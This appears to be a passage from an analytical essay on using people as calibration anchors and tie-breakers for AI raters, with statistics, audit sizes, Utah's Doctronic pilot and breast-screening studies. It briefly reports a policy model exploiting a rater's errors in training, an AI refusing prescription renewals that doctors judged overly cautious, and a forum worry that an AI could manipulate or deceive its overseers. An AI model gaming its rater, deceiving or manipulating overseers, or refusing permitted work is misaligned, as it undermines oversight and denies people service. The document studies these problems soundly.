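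GPT-5.2 matched people's choices more often, 72.05% of the time, in the 5,360 comparisons that involved an early version of GPT-4. But people had preferred the GPT-4 reply in about 76% of those comparisons, so a program that always picked it would have matched them more often than GPT-5.2 did. GPT-5.2 was not told which model had written which reply. The correlation between its choices and people's was 0.18, which Xu and Sun call a weak signal.

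Even so, 68% may not be far below the best possible score, because people also disagree with one another. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports a study with 288 participants in which two people judging the same pair agreed only 56.0% of the time. If a share p of people prefers the more popular option, two people picked at random agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

and this equals 0.56 when p is about 0.67. So an AI that always knew which option was more popular, but nothing about the particular person, could match her choice at most about 67% of the time. The AI rater in that study matched the majority on 72.0% of pairs. The researchers also left out one participant at a time and compared that person with the AI. In 84.1% of these comparisons, the AI agreed with the remaining participants at least as well as the person did.

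That study used a different task, so its ceiling doesn't apply to Xu and Sun's data. But it shows that an AI can be a better guide than a typical person to what people in general prefer, and still be a poor guide to what any one of them prefers.

### Simulated respondents

*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tried to simulate individual raters, to see whether an AI does better when it knows whom it is predicting. The researchers recruited 32 trained people, who compared pairs of chatbot replies for helpfulness, harmlessness or both, and could answer "neutral". Afterwards the raters watched recordings of their sessions and explained their reasoning aloud. The researchers then showed a language model up to eight of a rater's earlier judgments and asked it to predict how that rater would judge new pairs.

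With this material, models predicted a rater's judgments up to 9.9 percentage points more accurately than with no information about the rater. The spoken explanations helped most. Records of what a rater clicked on and how long she read were easier to collect, but often made the predictions worse. The models tested were well behind the best of 2026, so newer ones may do better.

Raters whose judgments were far from the consensus or who often answered "neutral" were harder to simulate. This is a serious weakness if simulated respondents are to replace real ones, because a majority vote already overrules people with unusual views, and a simulation would also be more likely to get those views wrong. Other researchers simulate respondents from interviews, surveys or demographic descriptions, but He and colleagues warn that a description of a person can contain too little information to predict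 what they will prefer on a particular task.

### Whose answer counts

When raters disagree, developers often take a majority vote or an average. That works well if everyone is trying to answer the same question and some make mistakes, but less well if they are applying different standards. A study by He and colleagues found signs that mistakes don't fully explain the differences between raters. People who often answered "neutral" on one task tended to do so on the other (a correlation of 0.73), so a dataset that drops ties loses more of some people's judgments than of others'.

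People are not perfectly consistent either. He et al. cite work suggesting that people's criteria can change as they check a model's outputs. If many raters work under the same pressure, their judgments may also shift in the same direction, and averaging them won't remove that error.

A developer who uses an AI rater is still choosing a standard. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four AI raters and found that their preferences differed. Three had a bias related to the length of replies, which the fourth, Skywork, lacked. A single figure for agreement with people can hide such differences, so a developer who picks a rater for its high score may adopt a standard without having examined it.

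Suppose 60% of the public thinks a tenant suffers hardship if she has to sell the car she uses to visit her mother, and 40% disagrees. Everyone is well informed and means what they say. The disability agency could follow the majority, give more weight to people who have lived on benefits, or leave the decision to an elected minister. The idea that people are the source of human values doesn't determine which people the agency should ask. An AI might predict the result of each method perfectly, but the agency would still need someone with the authority to choose one.

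### Forecasting a vote and casting one

Charlie's second objection in the forum discussion was that a committee reviewing an AI's proposals is a physical system, so a sufficiently capable AI could predict its verdict. The AI could then use the predicted verdict as feedback, and the committee would not need to meet. Charlie added that a real committee is easier to manipulate than a predicted one.

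Bridgers and colleagues replied that somebody would have to check the predictions, which takes human input. If the AI passed, people could be less involved, though checks should continue because values change and systems drift. They were also reluctant to assume that the AI knows best and to ignore people who disagree, and they warned that a capable AI might learn to deceive its overseers.

This answer works while the predictions are in doubt. It is less clear why the committee should keep meeting once they are not. Suppose an AI has correctly forecast every individual vote in ten elections, and the government proposes to cancel the next one and install the winner the AI predicts. If an election is only a way of measuring what voters want, the proposal would save a lot of money without losing anything.

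One objection to replacing elections with an AI's forecast of the vote is that the AI's record comes from elections that were held. People read about the candidates, argue and change their minds partly because they are going to vote. If they weren't, it would be unclear what the AI was forecasting. There would also be no ballots to check the forecast against, so the public could not detect a mistake or government tampering.

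Even if the AI is perfect and nobody can tamper with it, knowing what someone will decide is different from having her decision. I may know for certain that you will sell me your house, but I don't own it yet, and you can still refuse. Voters likewise give the winner an office by voting, and until they vote they can give it to somebody else. A forecast only describes how they will use that power. Scanlon's account suggests why people would care about this even if the winner were the same. Voting lets them act on their own view of how to live together, and taking the vote away treats their consent as a formality.

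Someone who values elections only for their results will not find this persuasive, and may reasonably ask whether an election with a known outcome is worth the money. That objection seems right for small matters. Few people would insist on a vote over the colour of the buses if an AI could reliably predict the result. Voters could even agree in a referendum to let forecasts fill some minor offices, provided they could call an ordinary election whenever they liked. The forecast would then get its authority from a choice the voters had made and could take back, as when the diner lets a friend order.

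## People as a calibration anchor for AI judgments

People have to keep checking AI raters because the raters' verdicts differ systematically from people's. Nobody can check millions of verdicts, so developers use a *calibration anchor*, a small set of human judgments that they use to measure and correct a much larger set of AI judgments. The value of people's role depends on how many human judgments the correction needs and how good those judgments must be.

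### How a small sample corrects a large one

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a system's outputs is acceptable. An AI rater can judge all of them, but if it is lenient, its pass rate will be too high no matter how many it judges. People can judge a random sample, but a small sample gives only a rough estimate. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines both sets of judgments.

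1. The AI rates every output.
2. People rate a random sample of the outputs.
3. The developer takes people's pass rate in the sample and subtracts the AI's pass rate in the same sample.
4. The developer adds this gap, which may be negative, to the AI's pass rate on everything.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, write the estimate in a form equivalent to

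estimate = A(all) + [H(sample) − A(sample)]

where A is the AI's pass rate and H is people's. The estimate is right on average even if the AI is badly biased, because any leniency that raises A(all) raises A(sample) by the same amount, and the two cancel. Its variance is

variance = Var(a) / N + Var(h − a) / n

where N is the number of outputs the AI rates, n is the number in the human sample, and a and h are the AI's and a person's verdicts on a single output (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail). Strictly, the formula assumes that the sample is separate from the N outputs, but this hardly matters when the sample is small. The square root of the variance is the standard error, which measures how far the estimate is likely to be from the true value.

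Say the AI passes 93% of 100,000 outputs. In a random sample of 1,000, people pass 90%. Another 4% of the sample passes only with the AI and 1% passes only with people, so the AI's pass rate in the sample is also 93%. The gap is −3 points, and the corrected estimate is 90%. The variance is

(0.93 × 0.07) / 100,000 + (0.05 − 0.03²) / 1,000 ≈ 0.00005

which gives a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. The 1,000 human ratings alone would have given 0.95 points, and the developer would have needed about 1,800 of them to get down to 0.7. So the AI's 100,000 ratings did the work of about 800 human ones. Without the correction, the AI's own figure of 93% would have had a standard error of only 0.08 points. It would have looked far more precise than either of the others while being three points off.

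In this example the corrected estimate is the same as people's pass rate in the sample. If the sample had happened to be unusually easy, the AI might have passed 94% of it against 93% of all the outputs, and the formula would have lowered people's figure by a point to compensate. The AI's ratings help by showing whether the sample resembles the other 99,000 outputs, though they can't show what people would think of those outputs.

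Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the human sample. If the AI rated a billion outputs instead of 100,000, the standard error would still be 0.7.

The corrected estimate can also be less precise than the human ratings alone if the AI's verdicts correlate only weakly with people's, because the gap between them is then noisy. Developers can avoid this by weighting the AI's ratings, with a weight close to zero when the AI is uninformative. The best weight in the example is about 0.8, though it barely improves the result.

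An older correction comes from medical testing. The developer uses the sample to estimate how often the AI passes good outputs and how often it fails bad ones, then uses those rates to correct the AI's overall pass rate. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large samples this correction is less precise than prediction-powered inference. In the example, the older correction also gives 90%, but with a standard error of 1.0 points, so the developer would have gotten a more precise estimate by ignoring the AI.

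### Why the saving is at most a factor of two for the newest models

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved that there is a limit to how many human ratings an AI rater can save. They compare the variance of an estimate from human labels alone with the variance after correction. For any unbiased method that uses the same data,

(variance from human labels alone) / (variance after correction) ≤ 1 / (1 − ρ²)

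where ρ is the correlation between the AI's verdicts and the human ones. A ratio of 2 means that the correction is worth as much as doubling the human labels. Their main theorem concerns an AI rater that agrees with the human verdicts at least half the time, but no more often than the model it is rating gets things right. In that case ρ² is at most one half, so the correction can at best halve the number of human labels a developer needs, even with unlimited AI ratings.

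This is because a good model makes few mistakes, and a rater that is no better makes at least as many. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time and the rater misjudges 5% of the model's answers. Half of the rater's errors are wrong answers it passes, and half are correct answers it fails. Then half of the answers the rater marks as failures are actually correct. Correction with such a rater is only as useful as having about 29% more human labels.

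The earlier example falls outside the theorem, because the AI rater agreed with people on 95% of outputs and the model it rated was right on only 90%. Dorner and colleagues have a more general version for such cases. If the rater makes half as many mistakes as the model, the gain is limited to a factor of four. The actual gain in the example was 1.8, so a developer shouldn't expect to reach the limit.

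Their experiments were consistent with this. They first used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and replaced the answer key with a language model's answers. The best possible saving stayed below a factor of two, except when the leading models of the time rated Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. They then used MT-Bench, in which experts choose the better of two chatbot replies, with GPT-4 as the rater. The factor came close to two for some models but never reached it. Letting the rater express degrees of confidence instead of a plain yes or no increased the saving somewhat, but not past a factor of two for the strongest models.

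All these models are old, but the theorem depends on how good the rater is relative to the model it rates, not in absolute terms. It therefore matters most for the strongest model, which has no stronger rater. The main exception is work that is much easier to check than to do. There, a rater that couldn't have done the work itself can still be more reliable than the model, and the saving can be much larger.

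A high rate of agreement with people guarantees very little about an AI rater, though developers often use it as a justification. A rater that passed every answer would agree with people 95% of the time about a model that is right 95% of the time, and its verdicts would contain no information. Dorner and colleagues show that a rater with 95% agreement can misstate a model's score by up to five points in either direction. Two models would therefore have to differ by more than ten points before the rater's uncorrected scores were sure to rank them correctly, and the leading models often differ by two or three.

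### Reusing the anchor

Since human labels stay expensive, a developer may be tempted to measure the AI rater's errors once and apply the same correction to every model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how this can go wrong. The paper summarises a rater's quality in a number called Youden's J:

J = (share of good answers the rater passes) + (share of bad answers the rater fails) − 1

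A perfect rater has a J of 1, and one that guesses has a J of 0. The same rater can have a different J for each model it rates. On biology questions from a harder version of MMLU, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 when rating answers by Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 0.09 when rating answers by Gemma 3 12B. If the correction uses the same J for both models, the resulting error grows in proportion to 1/J, so it is largest for poor raters. In the biology test, one comparison with a shared correction ranked the worse model higher with high confidence.

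In some of Fiedler's simulations, the shared correction was worse than no correction. It caused fewer problems on mathematics questions, because the raters treated the two models more alike. But a developer has to collect human labels for both models to find out whether a rater treats them alike, which uses up part of the saving. People therefore have to keep supplying labels for calibration, at least as long as new models keep coming.

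### When the anchor is wrong

Everything so far assumes that the human labels are correct. Prediction-powered inference estimates what people would say if they rated everything, so more data brings the estimate closer to the human answer, even if that answer is wrong. In the first example, 4% of the sample consisted of items that the AI passed and people failed. The method counts all of these as the AI's mistakes. If the people had misread the instructions and the AI had not, the correction would replace a true figure of 93% with a false one of 90%.

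Errors in a person's judgments can also reverse the ranking of two models scored against them. Suppose a person is right on 80% of a set of yes/no questions. Model A is right on 90% and model B on 95%, and both are right on every question the person gets right. A developer who doesn't know the true answers scores both models by the person's labels. Model A then scores 90% and model B scores 85%, because a model is marked wrong whenever it correctly disagrees with the person.

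| | Person right (80% of questions) | Person wrong (20% of questions) | Score by the person's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (truly 90%) | agrees on all 80 points | agrees on the 10 points it also gets wrong | 90% |
| Model B (truly 95%) | agrees on all 80 points | agrees on the 5 points it also gets wrong | 85% |

Model B scores five points lower because it is right more often. A perfect model would score 80%, and one that copied all the person's mistakes would score 100%. Dorner and colleagues prove the general result that if questions have two possible answers and several models are right wherever the rater is right, scoring the models by the rater's answers ranks them in exactly the reverse order of their accuracy.

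That assumption is strong, and much depends on it. If the person's mistakes were unrelated to the models' mistakes, A would score 74% and B 77%, which is the right order with a smaller gap. Only the questions on which the two models differ affect their order. If B is right on all of these, the person has to be right on more than half of them for B to come out ahead. A person who is right on 80% of all questions may well fall short of that, because the questions that separate two very good models tend to be hard. With more than two possible answers the effect is weaker, since a model and a person can give different wrong answers. But when Dorner and colleagues scored models on four-option questions using GPT-4's answers, 84% of which were right, the ranking was still badly distorted.

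Asking several people and keeping only the labels they agree on removes careless slips, but not mistakes that everyone makes. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of raters who count a pupil as engaged only if she raises her hand. They may agree with one another almost perfectly, yet they will all miss the quiet pupils who are paying attention. Thomas and colleagues want researchers to test labels against something outside the group of raters, such as whether the labels predict how much pupils later learn.

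The *alternative annotator test*, which Calderon, Reichart and Dror proposed in 2025, has the same weakness. It is meant to tell researchers whether an AI can fully replace human raters. Several people and the AI rate the same small set of items. The researchers leave out one person at a time and compare how well that person and the AI each agree with the others. The AI gets a small allowance because its labels are cheaper, and it passes if it then matches or beats at least half of the people. The comparison in *STATe-of-Thoughts* that left out one participant at a time follows the same idea.

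The test is a sensible way to find out whether an AI would fit in among a group of raters, but not whether it is better than they are. If three officials misread the rules in the same way, they will agree with each other, and an AI that reads the rules correctly will fail the test.

It therefore matters a great deal whose judgments the disability agency uses as the anchor. The officials' old decisions would make the AI look worse than it is, because those decisions matched the specialists' answers less often than the AI's did. The specialists are a better anchor for diagnosis and income, but perhaps only until the AI surpasses them. After that, the agency would need other evidence, such as later medical tests. The theorem about halving the labels applies to whatever the agency treats as ground truth, so the labels don't have to come from people.

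The question of what counts as hardship is different. If the agency's rules give a panel of citizens the authority to decide it, an AI that departs from the panel's considered view is wrong by definition. People can therefore remain the anchor for this question however capable the AI becomes.

### How many checks an audit needs

Showing that a serious error almost never happens takes far more checks than estimating a pass rate of about 90%. Suppose the agency wants to be 95% confident that its AI wrongly cancels a benefit in fewer than one case in 1,000. If the true error rate were exactly 0.1%, the chance that n randomly chosen cases contained no errors would be

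0.999ⁿ

If the AI's true error rate were 0.1%, the chance of finding no errors in n checks would fall below 5% when n is about 3,000, so the agency needs about 3,000 checks without an error. Dividing 3 by the error rate gives the approximate number of checks, so a limit of one in 100,000 would take 300,000. If the reviewers find one error, a limit of 0.1% takes about 4,700 checks.

These figures assume that reviewers notice every error. If they notice only 70%, an error rate of 0.1% looks like 0.07%, and the agency needs about 4,300 clean checks. If they notice half, it needs 6,000. This is a realistic worry, because CriticGPT found many errors in answers that human raters had passed. Careful checking is also slow. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers took 20 minutes per check, and at that rate 3,000 checks would take 1,000 hours.

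AI ratings can reduce this work when the error rate in question is fairly high. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, developed a test for whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit. People label a small sample, which shows how often an AI rater flags bad outputs (T) and how often it wrongly flags good ones (F). If the limit on failures is L, a model exactly at the limit would have a share of flagged outputs equal to

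F + (T − F) × L

The AI rater then labels a much larger set, and the model passes if the flagged share is below this number by a margin that includes an allowance for the uncertainty in T and F. In one illustration, Feng and colleagues use a limit of 25%, with 100 human labels and 10,000 AI ones.

The formula also shows why the approach helps little with rare errors. Suppose a rater catches 90% of bad outputs and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. If the limit on bad outputs is 25%, the rater would flag about 26% of outputs from a model at the limit and 5% from a flawless one, so the two are easy to tell apart. With a limit of 0.1%, the figures are 5.085% and 5%. Even 3,000 human labels would leave an uncertainty of about 0.4 points in the false-alarm rate, nearly five times the difference the agency is looking for. Feng and colleagues also found that uncertainty about the rater's error rates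 made their tests worse. Every practical method did worse than a hypothetical one that knew these rates exactly, and when the rater was poor enough, the human labels alone gave a better test.

### Choosing what people check

People who check a random sample of outputs spend much of their time on ones where they and the AI would obviously agree. In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) send people more of the cases in which the human verdict is hard to predict. One or more AI raters judge each case as it arrives. The system uses these judgments and the human labels so far to estimate how uncertain the human verdict is, and makes the chance of a human check proportional to that uncertainty. A case with even odds of a pass would be about three and a half times as likely to go to a person as one with a 98%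 chance.

Checking hard cases more often would normally bias the result, so each human label counts in inverse proportion to its case's chance of selection. If a case had a one-in-ten chance of a human check, its label counts as ten. Every case must also have some minimum chance of being checked. Otherwise people would never see the cases in which the AI is confident and wrong, and could not detect those errors from the data.

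The method also lets a developer check the results after every label and stop when they are precise enough. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is unreliable when used this way, because someone who checks often enough will eventually see a misleading result and may stop there. Gao and colleagues construct intervals that stay valid however often the developer checks. On data from Chatbot Arena, where the public compares chatbots' replies, the method needed about 870 human labels to reach an interval ten points wide, while the best competing method needed about 1,100.

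That saves 21%, which is useful but doesn't change the scale of the work. A developer who fixed the sample size in advance and checked the results only once could get an ordinary 95% interval of that width from about 385 human labels, without any AI. Much of the labeling in adaptive auditing is therefore needed to let the developer stop at any time.

Carefully choosing which outputs an expert reviews does not always help. Ye and Benton trained models against a cheap AI rater that an expert periodically corrected. They tried sending the expert the outputs on which the rater was least consistent, or those on which it disagreed most with the expert. Neither method made the corrected rater match the expert better than choosing outputs at random did.

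Their experiments also show that an anchor from the start of a run soon goes out of date when developers use it for training as well as measurement. The model in training learns to exploit the cheap rater's errors, so the rater agrees less with the expert as training goes on. When Ye and Benton corrected the rater only by changing its instructions, they used most of the expert's judgments to choose between versions of the rater and to detect when training started to do harm. This method gave Qwen3-8B, a small model learning to write short stories, about 35% of the improvement that full expert supervision would have given, with a fiftieth as many expert judgments. Retraining the rater on the expert's written comments gave about 80% of the improvement with a twentieth as many judgments, and all of it with a third as many.

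The expert's comments mattered more than its scores. A rater that learned only to predict the scores went wrong within 200 training steps each time, even after retraining on more data. The expert in this experiment was another AI, but if the same holds for human experts, a developer with a limited budget should ask them for reasons as well as scores. Even the method that used the fewest expert judgments used thousands.

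### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is testing a policy like this. Since January 2026, an AI system from Doctronic has questioned patients who want to renew a prescription for a chronic condition and decided whether the renewal is appropriate. It covers about 190 common drugs but may not prescribe anything new, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets a term of 12 months and requires monthly reports on how often doctors agree with the AI, with separate figures for approvals and denials. Either party can end the agreement at any time.

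The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), a letter to the state's medical board, describes three phases of doctors' review of prescription renewals. In the first, a doctor must approve every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, a doctor reviews each one soon afterwards. In the third, doctors check only a random sample, so they are no longer humans in the loop but a calibration anchor.

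Accounts differ on how many cases doctors must check first. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) gives the first 250 patients. Fortune (2026) reports the first 250 renewals in each category of medication, followed by 10% of later ones. The difference matters because 250 checks without an error show only that the error rate is probably below about 1.2%. Doctronic's founders told Fortune that tens of thousands of patients might use the system in its first year, and 1.2% of 20,000 renewals would be 240 mistakes. Checking 250 renewals in each category would at least reveal a drug type that the system handles badly.

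Seven months in, the pilot was still in its first phase, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The AI declined to renew in the other 28%. Doctors agreed with 69% of these refusals and called the rest overly cautious. Overall, doctors and the AI agreed about 85% of the time, but that figure doesn't distinguish between excess caution, which mostly delays a patient's refill, and wrong approvals, which can do harm.

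Doctronic also reported that either the first or a second doctor found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a second doctor reviewed only the cases the first had not approved, which could raise the figure but never lower it. A fairer check would also have had a second doctor review some of the approvals.

The doctors worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a side effect, the doctor might not have known to ask about it. They also reviewed the AI's work rather than deciding independently, which invites the confirmation bias that Recchia and colleagues found. The state has since started an independent review. To provide a proper anchor, some doctors would have to interview patients themselves and decide before seeing the AI's answer.

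In April, 11 of the medical board's 14 members signed a letter calling for the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused, saying that a doctor still reviewed every renewal, but that requirement applies only in the first phase. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no serious safety incidents. The office also passed on Doctronic's own analyses, which rated the risk as minor to moderate at most in cases where doctors and the AI disagreed. It did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Slides from the State of Utah list later changes, including outside validation of the company's data and the removal of one drug. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October the state's experiment also included pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI.

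In the third phase, doctors would need to stay practised enough at renewals to judge the sample well. The system may also change. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune it to approve more renewals, now that doctors have called many refusals too cautious. That is a reasonable use of the doctors' judgments, but the 91% applies to the system before tuning. The tuned version needs a new sample, because it will approve some patients whom the old one would have referred to a doctor.

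## People as tie-breakers on disputed and uncertain cases

A *tie-breaker* sees only the doubtful cases, unlike the doctors who check a random sample of prescription renewals. An agency can run two or more AI systems on every case and send her the ones they disagree on, or it can run a single system and send her the cases where that system reports low confidence. Her answer settles each case she receives, but she has no say over the rest.

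### How much a less accurate vote is worth

Suppose several voters answer a yes/no question, both answers are equally likely beforehand, and the voters make their mistakes independently. If a voter is right with probability p, her "yes" multiplies the odds that the answer is yes by p / (1 − p), and her "no" divides them by the same number. Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms. So the most accurate way to combine the votes is to give each voter the weight

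w = log(p / (1 − p))

and pick the answer with the larger total. Someone who guesses gets a weight of 0. A person who is right 60% of the time multiplies the odds by 1.5 and gets a weight of 0.41, while an AI that is right 95% of the time multiplies them by 19 and gets 2.94. If the two disagree, the odds are still almost 13 to 1 in the AI's favour. It would take eight such people, all disagreeing with the AI, to outvote it.

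Now suppose two of these AIs judge every case. When they agree, the person can't change the result. When they split, their weights cancel and her vote decides, however small its weight. They split whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which happens in 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of cases, and both are right in 90.25%. If the tie-breaker is right on a share q of the splits, overall accuracy is

0.9025 + 0.095 × q

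| Tie-breaker | Accuracy on splits (q) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% | 95% |
| Person | 60% | 95.95% |
| Third independent AI | 95% | about 99.3% |

When a coin toss breaks ties between the two AIs, the second AI adds nothing to the accuracy of the first. A person as tie-breaker adds almost one percentage point, and a third AI adds more than four. To match the third AI, the agency would need the majority vote of about 65 such people, each judging independently.

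If AI systems made their mistakes independently, nobody would choose a human tie-breaker for her accuracy. But a third AI that tends to make the same mistakes as the first two will be right on fewer than 95% of the cases where they disagree, and if it falls below the person's 60%, she is the better choice. For a less accurate person to be the better choice on accuracy alone, her errors must be less correlated with the two AIs' errors than a third AI's would be. She must also stay accurate on the cases where the two AIs disagree, which are probably harder than average for her too.

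Correlated errors keep cases from reaching the human tie-breaker. Suppose two AIs are each right 95% of the time, but both are wrong on 3% of cases, rather than the 0.25% expected if their errors were independent. They then disagree on only 4% of cases. On the 3% where they agree on the wrong answer, nobody checks, so even a perfect tie-breaker could raise accuracy only to 97%.

### How often AI systems make the same mistake

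*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) takes the comparisons in which at least one of two models is wrong and measures the share in which both give the same wrong answer. On a yes/no question, that is the share of failures that a search for disagreements would miss. It is about 2.6% for the two independent AIs above and 43% for the correlated pair.

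Real models are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when one model from Google and one from the company Writer both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 99.87% of the time, although neither company had publicly stated any direct relationship with the other. Errors were more similar between models with shared characteristics, and also between more accurate models. An agency that uses the two best AIs it can find is therefore more likely to get the same errors from both. The models in that study are old, but *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found much the same thing in October 2026. When models failed a question in this test of legal knowledge, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

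A majority vote of the 15 models in the Colombian test was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5%. Shared mistakes may not explain the whole gap, because a simple majority counts the weakest model's answer as much as the strongest's. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, including almost every question the majority got wrong. An agency could send a person every question on which any model disagreed with the majority. That would catch nearly all the majority's mistakes, but 15 models of unequal quality would probably disagree on a great many questions.

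Looking for low confidence may not catch shared mistakes either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. When models from the two companies gave the same wrong answer, they were usually confident, averaging about 85% for GPT-4.1 and 78% for Claude. The evidence is thin, with only 12 such mistakes and no statistically significant tendency to make them. But mistakes like these would get past both of the agency's filters. The obvious safeguard is for people to check a random sample too. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), Babaeipour, Charest and Wright did this when an AI settled differences over what clinical trial plans contained. People reviewed its low-confidence decisions and a random selection of the others.

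The main argument from accuracy for having a person break ties is that people seem to make different mistakes from AI, at least in an analysis of 40,000 medical diagnoses in which groups combining people and AI did best.

Agreement between AIs raises a different problem when the question is about values. Two systems that learned from the disability agency's old decisions may both conclude that selling a car to pay the rent is not hardship. No official would then see the case, though the AIs' agreement is no evidence that the public, or anyone with authority to speak for it, would accept that reading. A tie-breaker decides what hardship means only when the AIs disagree about it. The agency therefore needs another way for people to settle what the word covers, and can leave disputed facts to the tie-breaker.

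### Sending the AI's least confident cases to people

In their fact-checking experiment, Jain and colleagues tested the single-AI version of the role. They took 1,918 sentences from replies that Google's Gemini had given to real users, and trained fact-checkers supplied the correct verdicts. The AI rater, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. After discarding badly formatted attempts, the researchers took the most common verdict as the rater's answer. They measured its confidence as the share of attempts that gave that verdict, so confidence was low when the attempts often disagreed.

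Overall, the AI beat the people whom the researchers had recruited online by 87.7% to 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and a majority vote of several people was right 71.3% of the time. That is why handing those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain is simply

(share of cases sent to people) × (people's accuracy on them − AI's accuracy on them)

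or 0.146 × 10.8 points, which is about 1.6 points. How well people do on the other sentences makes no difference.

Jain and colleagues next gave people help from the AI on the 280 sentences it was least confident about, where people had done better than the AI. They tried nine forms of help, each with a separate group, and only one clearly improved accuracy. It showed people the AI's search results and the quotations it selected, but not its reasoning or verdict. Individual accuracy rose from 67.3% to 73.3%. In a follow-up with enough ratings for majority votes, the majority of people with this help were right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which brought accuracy on the whole set to 91.3%.

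People who saw the evidence, the reasoning and the AI's verdict were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Evidence alone raised accuracy to 79.3% when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Showing people AI arguments for both verdicts also did no harm, but it did not improve accuracy, and the researchers suspect that many people ignored the long text. Paying a bonus for accuracy did not stop people from relying too much on the AI.

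In a later wave, the evidence no longer made a significant difference. People from the same pool had more practice by then and were right on 82.7% of all sentences without any help. Sending them the low-confidence sentences still worked, with an overall accuracy of 90.3%, but showing them everything, including the AI's verdict and its confidence, now lowered individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may also explain part of the 91.3% in the follow-up, since people from earlier rounds could take part in it.

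They also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they reported the results, which probably makes the method look slightly better than it is. The AI rater is several generations old. A current one would make fewer mistakes, and people might not be better than it even on its hardest cases. The disability agency could test this by having officials decide some low-confidence claims without seeing the AI's answer, then having specialists check both decisions.

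Whoever sets the threshold decides how much authority people have. Raising it from 62% to 75% confidence would have given people 611 sentences to judge instead of 280. But people and the AI together were more accurate than the AI alone only at thresholds below about 74%, so raising it to 75% would have eliminated the gain in accuracy. If the threshold is set for accuracy, it will fall as the AI improves, and people will decide fewer cases.

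### When arbitrators overrule an AI that was right

Breast screening has produced much larger studies of people who settle disputes with an AI. Many European programmes have two people read every mammogram. Some cases, mainly those on which the readers disagree, go to arbitration, where experts decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. An AI can replace one of the two readers or join them as a third. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies with about a million screenings. Where an AI acted as an independent reader, programmes found about as many cancers as they did with two people, though some of the work they saved may have moved to arbitration.

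Few studies of breast cancer screening can show how often arbitrators wrongly overrule the AI, because women have no further tests when arbitrators dismiss its warning. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, added an AI to the usual two readers for 15,356 women in Germany. The AI alone flagged 10 of the 115 cancers found, and the number of cases the arbitrators had to discuss rose from 1,403 to 2,264. But the study counted a case as cancer-free whenever the arbitrators dismissed it, so it could not detect cancers they wrongly dismissed.

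Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, avoided this problem by using old mammograms from 50,000 women who had attended two London screening centres. They looked up which women had been diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. They compared the original two readers with a pairing of the first reader and Google's AI. Twenty-two experienced readers, working in pairs, arbitrated 8,732 cases under each centre's normal rules.

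After arbitration, the human–AI pairing had caught 49.2% of the cancers and the two people 48.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both figures are low because the total includes cancers that nobody found at the original screening. Those cancers came to light either at the next screening, three years later, or through symptoms before then. The AI had flagged many of them, but the arbitrators upheld few of its warnings.

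| Share flagged for recall | Cancers found between screenings | Cancers found at the next screening |
|---|---|---|
| Person and AI, before arbitration | 32.4% | 34.0% |
| Person and AI, after arbitration | 8.8% | 8.1% |
| Two people, before arbitration | 15.4% | 12.8% |
| Two people, after arbitration | 5.9% | 5.5% |

The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. Of the roughly 330 cancers that both the AI and the original readers had found, the arbitrators wrongly overruled the AI on 13, or about 4%. Of the roughly 105 that the AI had flagged but the original screening had missed, they wrongly overruled it on 80, or about 76%. They also rejected 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false alarms, or 74%. So among women whom the original screening had cleared, where the AI had most to add, the arbitrators rejected its warnings about as often when there was a cancer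 as when there was not.

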